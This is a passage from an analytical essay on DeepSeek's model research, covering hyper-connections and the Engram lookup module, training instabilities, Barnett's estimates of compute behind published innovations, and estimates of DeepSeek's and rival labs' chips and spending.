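Because the step adds to x instead of replacing it, the early signal reaches the last layer at full strength, and gradients travel back the same way. This residual connection is what makes very deep networks trainable. Hyper-connections instead carry several versions of the hidden state, called streams. DeepSeek uses four, which form the rows of a matrix X:

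X(l+1) = B · X(l) + C · F(A · X(l))

A holds four weights that blend the streams into one input, and C holds four weights that spread the output back across the streams. B is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes these weights from the token's state. They add very little arithmetic because they are few compared with the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that most of the benefit comes from the mixing matrix B. In a preliminary test, learning B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning A and C as well brought the reduction to 0.027. But B also makes deep models unstable, because the early signal passes through every B in turn and any amplification compounds. Xie and colleagues measured a combined amplification of up to 3,000 times across the 60 mixing matrices of a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes an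 average of only 14 per cent per matrix. About a quarter of the way through training, the loss suddenly jumped.

Their remedy requires every row and column of B to add up to one and allows no negative numbers. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the streams' total stays the same. If two streams hold 10 and 2, and the mixing weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. Multiplying any number of such matrices together produces another of the same kind, so the signal cannot grow with depth.

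To build B, the software takes the exponential of each entry to make it positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows for 20 rounds. Stopping there leaves a small error, and the combined amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model reached about 1.6. *KromHC* (2026) proposes a rival version and objects that the procedure needs custom kernels and does not guarantee the property it aims for. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that the constraint restores stability but argues that it limits what the model can express. This is plausible because repeated averaging can only draw the streams closer together.

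Xie and colleagues trained models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 39, 105 and 262 billion tokens, respectively. The constrained version's advantage over ordinary connections shrank only slightly as the models grew. At 27 billion parameters, its loss was 0.021 lower than the baseline's and all eight benchmark scores were higher, with BBH rising from 43.8 to 51.0 and MMLU from 59.0 to 63.4. The unconstrained version trained unstably but also beat the baseline on all eight, scoring 48.9 on BBH and 63.0 on MMLU. The constraint therefore added little quality at this size, and its main value was in guarding against instability in larger models.

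Without special code, maintaining four streams takes about 11 times the memory traffic of an ordinary connection, and chips that hold successive groups of layers must pass on four times as much data. To reduce this overhead, DeepSeek wrote fused kernels, recomputed some results instead of storing them, and fitted the additional communication into its DualPipe schedule. It reports that, with these changes, the extra streams lengthened training by 6.7 per cent.

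Both V4 models use the method with the same four streams and 20 rounds as the 3-billion-parameter test. DeepSeek published no comparison at V4's size, although Xie and colleagues mention larger in-house runs that supported their results. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek changed one detail:

X(l+1) = B(l) · X(l) + C(l) · F(A(l−1) · X(l))

In V4, the chip read the whole state once to compute A and again to blend the streams. It now uses A from the previous step, so it can do both in one pass, halving the memory traffic when serving users. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the loss of quality negligible but gives no figures.

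### Engram, a lookup table beside the experts

Much of any text consists of names and fixed phrases. A transformer has no lookup table for them, so it works them out layer by layer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's state at the last word represents the country in the first layers, the title by the fourth layer, and the person only at the sixth.

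DeepSeek's Engram module stores patterns in large tables and looks them up by the last two and last three tokens. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or spacing, which cuts the 128,000-token vocabulary by 23 per cent. That still leaves almost 10 billion possible pairs and about a quadrillion triples, far too many to give each its own row. The module therefore uses a fixed formula, called a hash function, to assign each pair or triple to a row, and unrelated phrases sometimes share one. To reduce the effect of this overlap, it uses eight hash functions with separate tables, since two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.

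The module joins the rows it finds into one vector e and adds it to the hidden state h through a gate. Leaving out normalisation and a short convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens, the computation is:

α = sigmoid[ h · (K · e) / √d ]

h ← h + α · V · e

K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the hidden state. When the stored pattern does not fit the context, α falls towards zero and the module adds almost nothing.

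A lookup reads the same small number of rows however large the table is, so a bigger table adds parameters but no arithmetic. The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the software can fetch those rows early from a server's ordinary memory. It cannot do this with experts, because the router chooses them only when the token reaches the layer.

Cheng and colleagues settled the design using a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding a table of 1.6 billion parameters cut the loss from 1.808 to 1.768. A single table worked best at the second layer, and splitting it between the second and sixth worked slightly better still. Removing the gate or the merging of tokens clearly hurt performance, while removing the convolution hardly mattered. Including four-token phrases made the model slightly worse, though the team thought a larger table might change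 this.

Those runs gave the Engram models extra parameters. In the next runs, the team fixed the total at 5.7 and 9.9 billion and moved parameters from the experts to the table. The loss was lowest when the table received 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that any one token leaves inactive. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving much more to the table made the model worse.

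The team then built a 27-billion-parameter model that replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer with a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters, and a 40-billion-parameter model with a lookup table of 18.5 billion. The comparison table shows both models alongside their baseline and the constrained model from the hyper-connections paper.

| Model | BBH | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
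| Hyper-connections paper, constrained model, 27 billion | 51.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Engram paper, baseline, 27 billion | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 28.3 | 48.8 |
| Engram paper, with Engram, 27 billion | 55.9 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
| Engram paper, with Engram, 40 billion | 57.5 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 30.6 | 51.8 |

Engram helped more with the reasoning tasks in BBH than with the factual questions in TriviaQA, although a lookup table would be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table frees some of the model's layers for other work. In a comparison of internal states, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the baseline. When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its reading comprehension scores, so the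 table did hold many of the facts.

The models in the first two rows have nearly the same architecture, and DeepSeek trained both on 262 billion tokens. Yet the Engram paper's baseline scored 6 points lower on MMLU, 9 points lower on TriviaQA and 5 points higher on GSM8K. The optimisers differed, and the training text probably did too. These gaps are as large as the gains either paper reports, so scores should be compared only within one series of tests.

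The Engram model reached the baseline's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09. After both models received the same further training on long texts, the Engram model correctly answered 97.0 per cent of questions about several planted facts, compared with 84.2 per cent for the baseline.

V4 came out three months after the Engram paper but did not include the module. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. DeepSeek placed the Engram tables at the second and fifteenth layers, as in the 27-billion-parameter test, though it now justifies the positions by the need to balance memory during training. It dropped the convolution and added four-token phrases. The tables hold about 27 per cent of the inactive parameters, close to the best share in the small tests. But the small models had about 10 total parameters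 for each active one, while V4.1-Flash has 47, so DeepSeek used a similar split far outside the range it had tested. It published no version of V4.1-Flash without Engram.

The module saves chip memory mainly during serving. On H800s, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed two small dense models by 1.9 and 2.8 per cent. In pre-training, DeepSeek spreads the table over the chips' own memory. The usual optimiser would have needed much more of that memory, so the engineers replaced it for these parameters. They also keep the table on the chips when the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, because ordinary memory sometimes ran out.

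### Who starts the experiments

In interviews with the Chinese business news site 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said latent attention began with one young researcher, who had summarised how attention designs had evolved and then thought of an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which took several months to make the idea work. Liang said that any researcher could use chips in the training cluster without approval, and that management assigned more resources once an idea showed promise. He said he hired mainly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and valued curiosity above experience. He also said nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas.

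This account comes from a chief executive who was competing for recruits, and no outsider has confirmed the rule about chips. The rule is plausible for the smallest tests. At the speed of V3's training run, one server of eight H800s would take about 15 hours to run the 3-billion-parameter hyper-connections test and four weeks to run the 27-billion-parameter one.

Outside evidence on hiring partly supports Liang. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had some experience at American institutions. DeepSeek therefore did draw on people with overseas training, but this does not contradict Liang directly because the study covered more papers than V2. The study also counted careers, so it cannot show who contributed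 the important ideas.

The author lists suggest that experience builds up inside the company. Six people, including Liang, appear on the papers on expert splitting, hyper-connections and Engram, which span two years. A new lab could copy the test sizes from these papers, but it would lack people who have already seen which small results hold up in larger models. Three of the 17 people on Dai and colleagues' expert-splitting paper and a joint first author of the Engram paper listed a Chinese university as well as DeepSeek, though.

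### What small models miss

Hyper-connections show how a small test can miss a problem. If every mixing matrix amplified the signal by about 14 per cent, the 24 matrices in the 12-layer test model would amplify it about 25 times. The 60 matrices in the 27-billion-parameter model would amplify it about 3,000 times, and the 122 in V4-Pro about 12 million times. Real amplification varies from layer to layer, but a small model can still work despite a fault that could ruin a deeper one.

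DeepSeek solved that problem before it trained V4, but others appeared during the run. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the loss spiked repeatedly, and restarting from an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two remedies:

- Anticipatory routing chooses each token's experts with a copy of the parameters from some steps earlier, so that a sudden change in the model does not immediately change the routing. The extra forward pass adds about 20 per cent to training time, so the software rolls back a little and switches the method on only after a spike.
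- Clamping limits the numbers inside each expert. DeepSeek kept one of the two quantities that an expert multiplies together between −10 and 10, and capped the other at 10.

DeepSeek says both worked without reducing quality, but why they work remains an open question. Without an explanation, nobody can predict whether they will work in a larger model. V4.1-Flash kept the clamping, and DeepSeek reports no instability while training it on 45 trillion tokens. This is encouraging, but it does not show that clamping kept training stable, because V4.1-Flash is less than half the size of V4-Pro and differs from it in many other ways.

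DeepSeek acknowledges that it kept many preliminarily validated components in V4 to reduce risk. Removing a component needs testing, just as adding one does, and a mistake could spoil a training run of 33 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash then dropped several of V4's features, including the heavily compressed attention layers and the hash routing in the first few layers, so each released model also serves as a full-size test for the next.

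Small runs can also give misleading results about training data. DeepSeek chose the text mixture for V4.1-Flash by testing at increasing model sizes and token counts, because small experiments mostly measure the quality of individual samples. It removed machine-written text that largely rephrases existing material because it believes such text may do harm over a long training run.

Testing in stages saves compute mainly by exposing bad ideas early. For instance, DeepSeek learned from a 16-billion-parameter model, rather than from V3 itself, that square scaling blocks made FP8 training diverge. The largest published hyper-connections test used about 1/1,500 of the compute of V4-Pro's pre-training. But the most convincing checks came from much larger models, such as the 230-billion-parameter pair for FP8 and the conversion of a finished 671-billion-parameter model to sparse attention. At the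 speed of V3's training run, a lab with 256 H800s could finish the smallest hyper-connections test in about half an hour, while the sparse attention conversion would take all its chips four weeks.

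## Compute used in the published experiments

Papers that introduce a method usually give the size of the models trained and the number of tokens used, which is enough to estimate how much compute the experiments took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) made such estimates for 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours limits on AI development, and he wanted to know whether capping compute would slow the invention of new methods. He concluded that a cap alone probably would not slow it dramatically. In his data, however, DeepSeek's own methods took far more compute than most of the others.

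### How Barnett estimated the compute

Llama 3 builds on two earlier Meta models and V3 builds on DeepSeek-V2, so Barnett searched the papers on all five models for the methods they used. He included a method only if one of these models used it or a paper cited it as the inspiration for something the model used. He then read the paper that introduced each method and estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in that paper, including ablations. He also estimated hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the chips the researchers had.

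The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, a rule of thumb that *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models. If a paper leaves out the model's size or the amount of data, a reader can instead multiply the chips' speed by the running time, the other approach that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. Barnett also got some numbers from the papers' authors.

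"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The runs used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which one H800 running at a third of its peak speed would complete in about 34 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Eight of them are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, such as splitting a model over more chips. Because the result cannot change, researchers don't need to train a model to check its quality, but they need many chips to see whether the method works at scale. One such technique, a 2021 scheme for combining several ways of splitting a model, was tested on hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

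### Half of the innovations under a cap

Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half.

The result for GPT-2 depends on its training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates, from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) put the training text at 28 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP for a single pass. Barnett took his value from Epoch AI's database. The choice of estimate changes the count only moderately, since 15 of the 36 innovations used less compute than the lowest estimate and 21 used less than the highest.

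The date of an innovation matters much more. Of the 28 innovations from 2023 or earlier, 21 fit under the highest estimate, but none of the eight from 2024 does. "About half" is therefore an average over a decade in which experiments grew rapidly. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, FLOP grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. The computing speed that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

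Barnett projected these trends to 2028 and got a median of 10^24 FLOP per innovation and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. However, the growth in compute used does not necessarily mean that innovations need more compute. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments, so some of the growth may reflect the hardware they had available.

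The hardware result is weaker than the FLOP result because Barnett found hardware information for only 23 innovations, 14 of which fit within the eight-H100 cap. Of the 13 without hardware information, 12 took more FLOP than the highest estimate for GPT-2, so the missing cases are mostly compute-heavy. At most 14 of the 36 innovations fit within both caps, because many of the methods that need few FLOP need many chips.

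### DeepSeek's five entries

Barnett counted 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek developed five. The table gives his FLOP estimates in H800 GPU-hours, assuming the chips sustain a third of their 16-bit peak speed, as they did in V3's final training run.

| Method | Date of paper | FLOP | H800 GPU-hours | Multiple of the highest GPT-2 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts (DeepSeekMoE) | January 2024 | 1.19 × 10^23 | 100,000 | 48 |
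| Latent attention | May 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 131,000 | 62 |
| Fill-in-the-middle validation | June 2024 | 8.64 × 10^22 | 73,000 | 35 |
| Load balancing with biases | August 2024 | 2.76 × 10^21 | 2,300 | 1.1 |
| Multi-token prediction | December 2024 | 1.74 × 10^23 | 147,000 | 70 |
| Total | | 5.4 × 10^23 | 453,000 | |

For latent attention, the conversion is:

1.56 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 1/3) ≈ 131,000 GPU-hours

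At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $263,000. The GPU-hour estimate depends on the assumed speed. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, assumed 30 to 50 per cent of peak for such conversions, which would give 88,000 to 146,000 GPU-hours.

All five entries exceed even the highest estimate for GPT-2, so Barnett's main result does not hold for the methods that DeepSeek developed itself. Load balancing exceeds that estimate by only 10 per cent, well within the uncertainty of both numbers, but the other four are at least 35 times as high. Eight of the 12 methods that DeepSeek borrowed do fit under the cap, including the transformer, rotary position encoding and the AdamW optimiser.

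The total of 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP is about 16 per cent of the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 used in V3's final training run. It is 1.7 times the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) for training GPT-3. These experiments were very large by the standards of a university group, but DeepSeek could have run all of them in about nine days on the 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

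### Multi-token prediction and other borrowed ideas

Multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, so that it learns more from each position in the text. V3 uses a small additional module to predict the token after next, and training minimises

loss = −log P(token t+1) − λ · log P(token t+2)

where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token and λ sets how much the second prediction counts. After training, a server can drop the module or use it to guess a token in advance, which the main model then checks.

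Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta introduced the idea in April 2024. Their experiments took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any other entry in Barnett's catalogue and more than twice what DeepSeek used to test its own version. OpenAI researchers introduced fill-in-the-middle training in 2022 with 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP of experiments, which is less than Barnett's figure for DeepSeek's validation of it. The method moves the middle of a document to the end, so that the model learns to fill a gap between two existing passages, which is useful for writing code.

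Nearly half of the compute in DeepSeek's five entries went on ideas that American companies had already published. Borrowing saved DeepSeek the experiments needed to find out which ideas were worth trying, but it still had to test them on its own architecture. The other labs' experiments on the 12 borrowed methods used about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's five entries, and two thirds of that was Meta's work on multi-token prediction. Including these experiments roughly doubles an estimate of the compute used to develop V3's methods.

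### Checking the entries against DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek's papers give enough detail to rebuild some of Barnett's numbers. For the two pairs of models that tested latent attention in the V2 paper, the rule of thumb gives:

16B pair: 6 × (2.5 + 2.4) billion × 1.33 trillion = 3.9 × 10^22

250B pair: 6 × (25.0 + 21.5) billion × 420 billion = 11.7 × 10^22

These four models took 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP in total, exactly the figure in Barnett's entry, so the entry appears to leave out the three 7-billion-parameter models used in the same paper to test grouped-query and multi-query attention. Those three took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the four he counted.

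The total for DeepSeekMoE is less clear. The paper compares six large models that took about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, two and a half times Barnett's figure. Two of them were dense models from DeepSeek's previous generation, and without them the total is 1.16 × 10^23 FLOP, close to his figure. Leaving them out is reasonable if DeepSeek had trained them anyway.

The fill-in-the-middle entry, by contrast, is probably too high. DeepSeek's smaller coding model of June 2024 had 2.4 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek continued its pre-training for 6 trillion tokens. The entry's 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP equals 6 × 2.4 billion × 6 trillion. It therefore apparently counts the training of this released model, which used fill-in-the-middle as one part of its recipe, rather than a separate experiment.

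The catalogue also has no entry for DeepSeek's tests of FP8 training, although it includes three outside papers on 8-bit numbers. If the two pairs of models in DeepSeek's tests had about as many active parameters as the V2 test models, the four runs took roughly 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any of the five entries in the table.

The published experiments total about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 27 per cent of V3's final run, if the coding model is left out and the three attention models and the FP8 tests are added. This figure is rough because DeepSeek may have used some runs for more than one comparison. It equals about 750,000 H800 GPU-hours, less than 1 per cent of what 10,000 chips could supply in a year. Even this fuller count is therefore a very small share of the compute that a lab of DeepSeek's size could have used.

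### Compute used and compute needed

Barnett describes his estimates as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and early trials. If DeepSeek used ten FLOP on unpublished experiments for every one in the table, the total would be about 5.9 × 10^24, or 1.8 times V3's final run, and would have taken 2,048 H800s about 100 days. Nobody outside the company knows the real ratio. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out. Estimates of the labs' total spending on experiments offer another way to approach the question.

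His figures also leave out later tests at larger scale. The load-balancing entry is small because it covers only DeepSeek's first paper on the method, not the comparisons on larger models that DeepSeek ran for V3. The figures also exclude the earlier research that each method builds on and all post-training work, including GRPO, DeepSeek's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning.

But Barnett points out that the estimates are not a lower bound on the compute the methods required, because researchers with less compute could have used it more efficiently. DeepSeekMoE suggests how much less could have sufficed, since two of its 2-billion-parameter test models, one with the older expert layout and one with DeepSeek's, were enough to show that DeepSeek's had lower loss. Each took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than the lowest estimate for GPT-2. The full estimate for DeepSeekMoE is about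 330 times the total for these two runs. Almost all the compute went on testing whether the gain held in larger models and on building one good enough to release.

A lab under a tight compute cap might therefore have discovered fine-grained experts, but only by trusting a result from a very small model. Relying on such small models is a serious handicap for some methods. Hyper-connections become unstable mainly in deep models, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some advances help small models while others help only as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the field's measured progress to gains that depend on scale.

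Barnett did not model how researchers would adapt to scarcity. His data come from a period when the leading labs had plenty of compute, and he expects that under scarcity they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. Such adaptation would make a cap less damaging than his count suggests. People who say that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive are describing the same kind of adaptation, but the study is not evidence for their claim. It measures how much compute researchers used and does not compare labs that were short of chips with labs that were not.

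Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the hardware there is probably sufficient for current research. He is right about the published experiments, because DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 250 times the capacity of his eight-H100 cap. But DeepSeek may not have been able to explore as many ideas as a lab with ten times the chips. The catalogue is also a poor guide to how inventive Chinese labs are compared with American ones. Companies tend to cite their own work, as Barnett notes, which inflates DeepSeek's share, while the closed American labs publish too little to be counted. Apart from DeepSeek's five, only one of the 36 entries, rotary position encoding, came from China.

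Barnett presented the study as initial work at a workshop in July 2025, and its newest entry is V3's multi-token prediction. DeepSeek's later papers do not consistently continue the upward trend he found. The two 27-billion-parameter models in the Native Sparse Attention paper together took about 10^22 FLOP in their main pre-training, and the three of that size in the hyper-connections paper took about 2 × 10^22. Both totals are well below most of the 2024 entries. But converting the finished V3.1 model to sparse attention took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any of those five models. The hyper-connections paper also mentions larger, unpublished in-house runs, so a count based on papers would miss some of DeepSeek's most compute-intensive tests.

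## What the labs spent on chips, experiments and training runs

The published experiments behind V3's methods took roughly 750,000 GPU-hours, but papers leave out most failed attempts, and DeepSeek does not publish accounts. Evidence on its total spending comes from the costs it has reported for two models, outside estimates of its chips, and the finances of two publicly listed Chinese rivals.

### The $5.576 million run

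DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, is the price of 2,788,000 hours of H800 GPU time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training took 2,664,000 of those hours, further training on long texts 119,000 and post-training 5,000. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of the R1-series model whose answers DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

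CSIS and *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a post from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the figure as the cost of pre-training alone. That is slightly wrong, because the figure includes $248,000 for the later stages. Many commentators made a much larger mistake by taking it for the cost of developing the model.

The price of $2 an hour is reasonable. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. Over four years of constant use, that comes to $0.86 an hour before electricity, networking and buildings. But a lab that owns its chips has to pay for them in full, and at Lambert's price the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost $61 million, 11 times the published figure.

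V3's reported GPU-hours are also plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and the amount of training text, assuming chips that sustain about a third of an H800's peak speed. V3's reported hours imply about the same speed. This agreement shows that the hours are normal for a run of this size, but not which chips DeepSeek used.

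Other labs' chip-hours have also been published. Interconnects reports them for Llama, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) for Apertus and gpt-oss, and *Olmo 3* (2025) for Olmo 3 itself. The table prices every run at $2 per chip-hour, regardless of the type of chip.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | GPU-hours | Chip | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 30.8 million | H100 | $61.6 million |
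| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 70 billion | about 6 million | H200 | about $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 2.8 million | H800 | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 billion | 2.1 million | H100 | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 1.4 million | H100 | $2.75 million |

V3 used an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and scored higher on most tests, so it was trained more efficiently than Meta's dense model. But OpenAI, which could buy any chip it wanted, released gpt-oss eight months after V3 and used fewer chip-hours, although for a much smaller model. The Olmo figure covers 56 days on 1,024 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Olmo's developers say this was the time needed to apply their best recipe, without trying new research ideas that might have taken longer.

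### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because it would have shown that the company owned more chips than people believed. That September, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000, again at $2 an hour, with the version of the paper in *Nature*.

DeepSeek used 101,000 of the 147,000 H800-hours to train R1-Zero, 5,000 to prepare training examples and 41,000 to train R1. The reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours respectively. The total is about 5 per cent of the compute in V3's final run, which used four times as many chips, so the disclosure does not support SemiAnalysis's suspicion. However, the figures are DeepSeek's own and are incomplete.

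The main omission is V3, the base model DeepSeek turned into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. Before rounding, the two published figures total $5.87 million. DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give the hours used. Its cost table omits the six smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

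Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates in a footnote that training R1, including its base model, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It guesses that o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 resembled, took ten times as much. Epoch AI calls this guess speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

High-Flyer had one GPU at the start, 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019, according to Liang Wenfeng. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. Patel and colleagues say it bought the A100s in 2021, before the export controls. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 A100s have about 1.5 times the peak speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. DeepSeek therefore began with a stock of older chips that could run many small experiments while the H800s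 were busy.

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published a much larger estimate, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. CSIS gives the breakdown as at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus the 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis is less specific about the H20s and mentions orders for many more of them.

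The chip count overstates computing speed because an H20 is only 15 per cent as fast as an H100. Based on the CSIS breakdown, the 50,000 Hopper chips are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s for training, and the A100s add the equivalent of another 3,200.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek had spent a total of about $1.6 billion on servers, which cost $944 million to operate, and said they were confident it had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same post, gives $1.3 billion for the servers, so SemiAnalysis may have revised the number. CSIS says the chip counts rest on anonymous industry sources. Nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check those sources, and the only chips DeepSeek has confirmed using for V3 and R1 are H800s and A100s.

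DeepSeek's job advertisements offered recruits access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use, which is consistent with it having a large stock, though recruiters have reason to exaggerate. When its app became popular in early 2025, however, DeepSeek suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that DeepSeek lacked the capacity to serve them.

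High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips for trading, research, training and serving models. The chips are also spread across several sites. This explains why a company with tens of thousands of chips trained V3 on only 2,048, since chips in separate buildings cannot easily work on one model.

### Estimating the cost of experiments

Shortly after V3's release, Lambert estimated that the experiments behind its pre-training took two to four times the compute of the final run. He based this on labs' normal practice of trying ideas in thousands of runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so that they spend little time on full-size models that fail. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find the post-training recipe for Tülu 3, and a published cost would include only one of them.

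Lambert's range equals 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. That is 7 to 15 times the compute used for the experiments in DeepSeek's papers. The estimate is an informed guess, since Lambert has not worked at DeepSeek, and it excludes other projects that fed into V3, such as an early version of R1.

The chips that SemiAnalysis describes could easily supply even his upper figure. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could supply 175 million GPU-hours a year. V3's final run, plus four times as much compute for experiments, would use 14 million of those, or 8 per cent. The rest could have gone to serving users, High-Flyer's trading models and other research, or some of the chips could have sat idle. The estimated stock could also be too high. DeepSeek has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

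Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek spends close to $500 million a year on its operations, including at least hundreds of millions on compute. Salaries are a much smaller part. Lambert says a team the size of V3's 139 technical authors could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At that rate, 139 people would cost $14 million to $28 million a year, not counting any of the million-dollar offers that SemiAnalysis reports for star candidates.

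Spreading SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion and $944 million over four years gives about $640 million a year, which is consistent with Lambert's total. The two estimates are not independent, though, because Lambert cited an earlier SemiAnalysis count of DeepSeek's chips and modelled ownership costs in the same way.

### MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI

MiniMax and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had to publish their finances when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported about $180 million of research and development spending for the first nine months of 2025, and Zhipu reported about 2.2 billion yuan, roughly $300 million, for 2024. Both companies spent most of that money on computing services.

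MiniMax reported a cost of $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning, which is 0.3 per cent of its research spending over nine months. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the reported cost excludes the base model and MiniMax also develops speech and video models. Even so, it shows that the cost of a well-publicised run can be a poor guide to a lab's budget.

Epoch AI concludes that both companies spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. This split depends on an estimate of the final runs' cost, because companies do not normally separate the two in their accounts. The finding casts doubt on the claim that a lab can save its research budget by copying, since both firms could adopt the methods in DeepSeek's papers and still had to spend most of their research compute finding out what worked in their own models.

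OpenAI divides its compute similarly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and the rest on serving users. Less than half of the research and development spending went to final training runs of released models. A large experiment budget is therefore normal at a lab with plenty of chips as well as at labs short of them, and there is little reason to expect DeepSeek to differ.

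In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI had spent even more. These figures compare spending, so the gap in computing work would be different if the companies paid different prices per chip-hour. If the figures include the cost of serving customers, as total compute spending normally would, the gap in research compute could also be smaller, because the American companies have many more users. The comparison does not cover DeepSeek, ByteDance or Alibaba, whose compute budgets are larger or unknown.

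### V4 and the money raised in 2026

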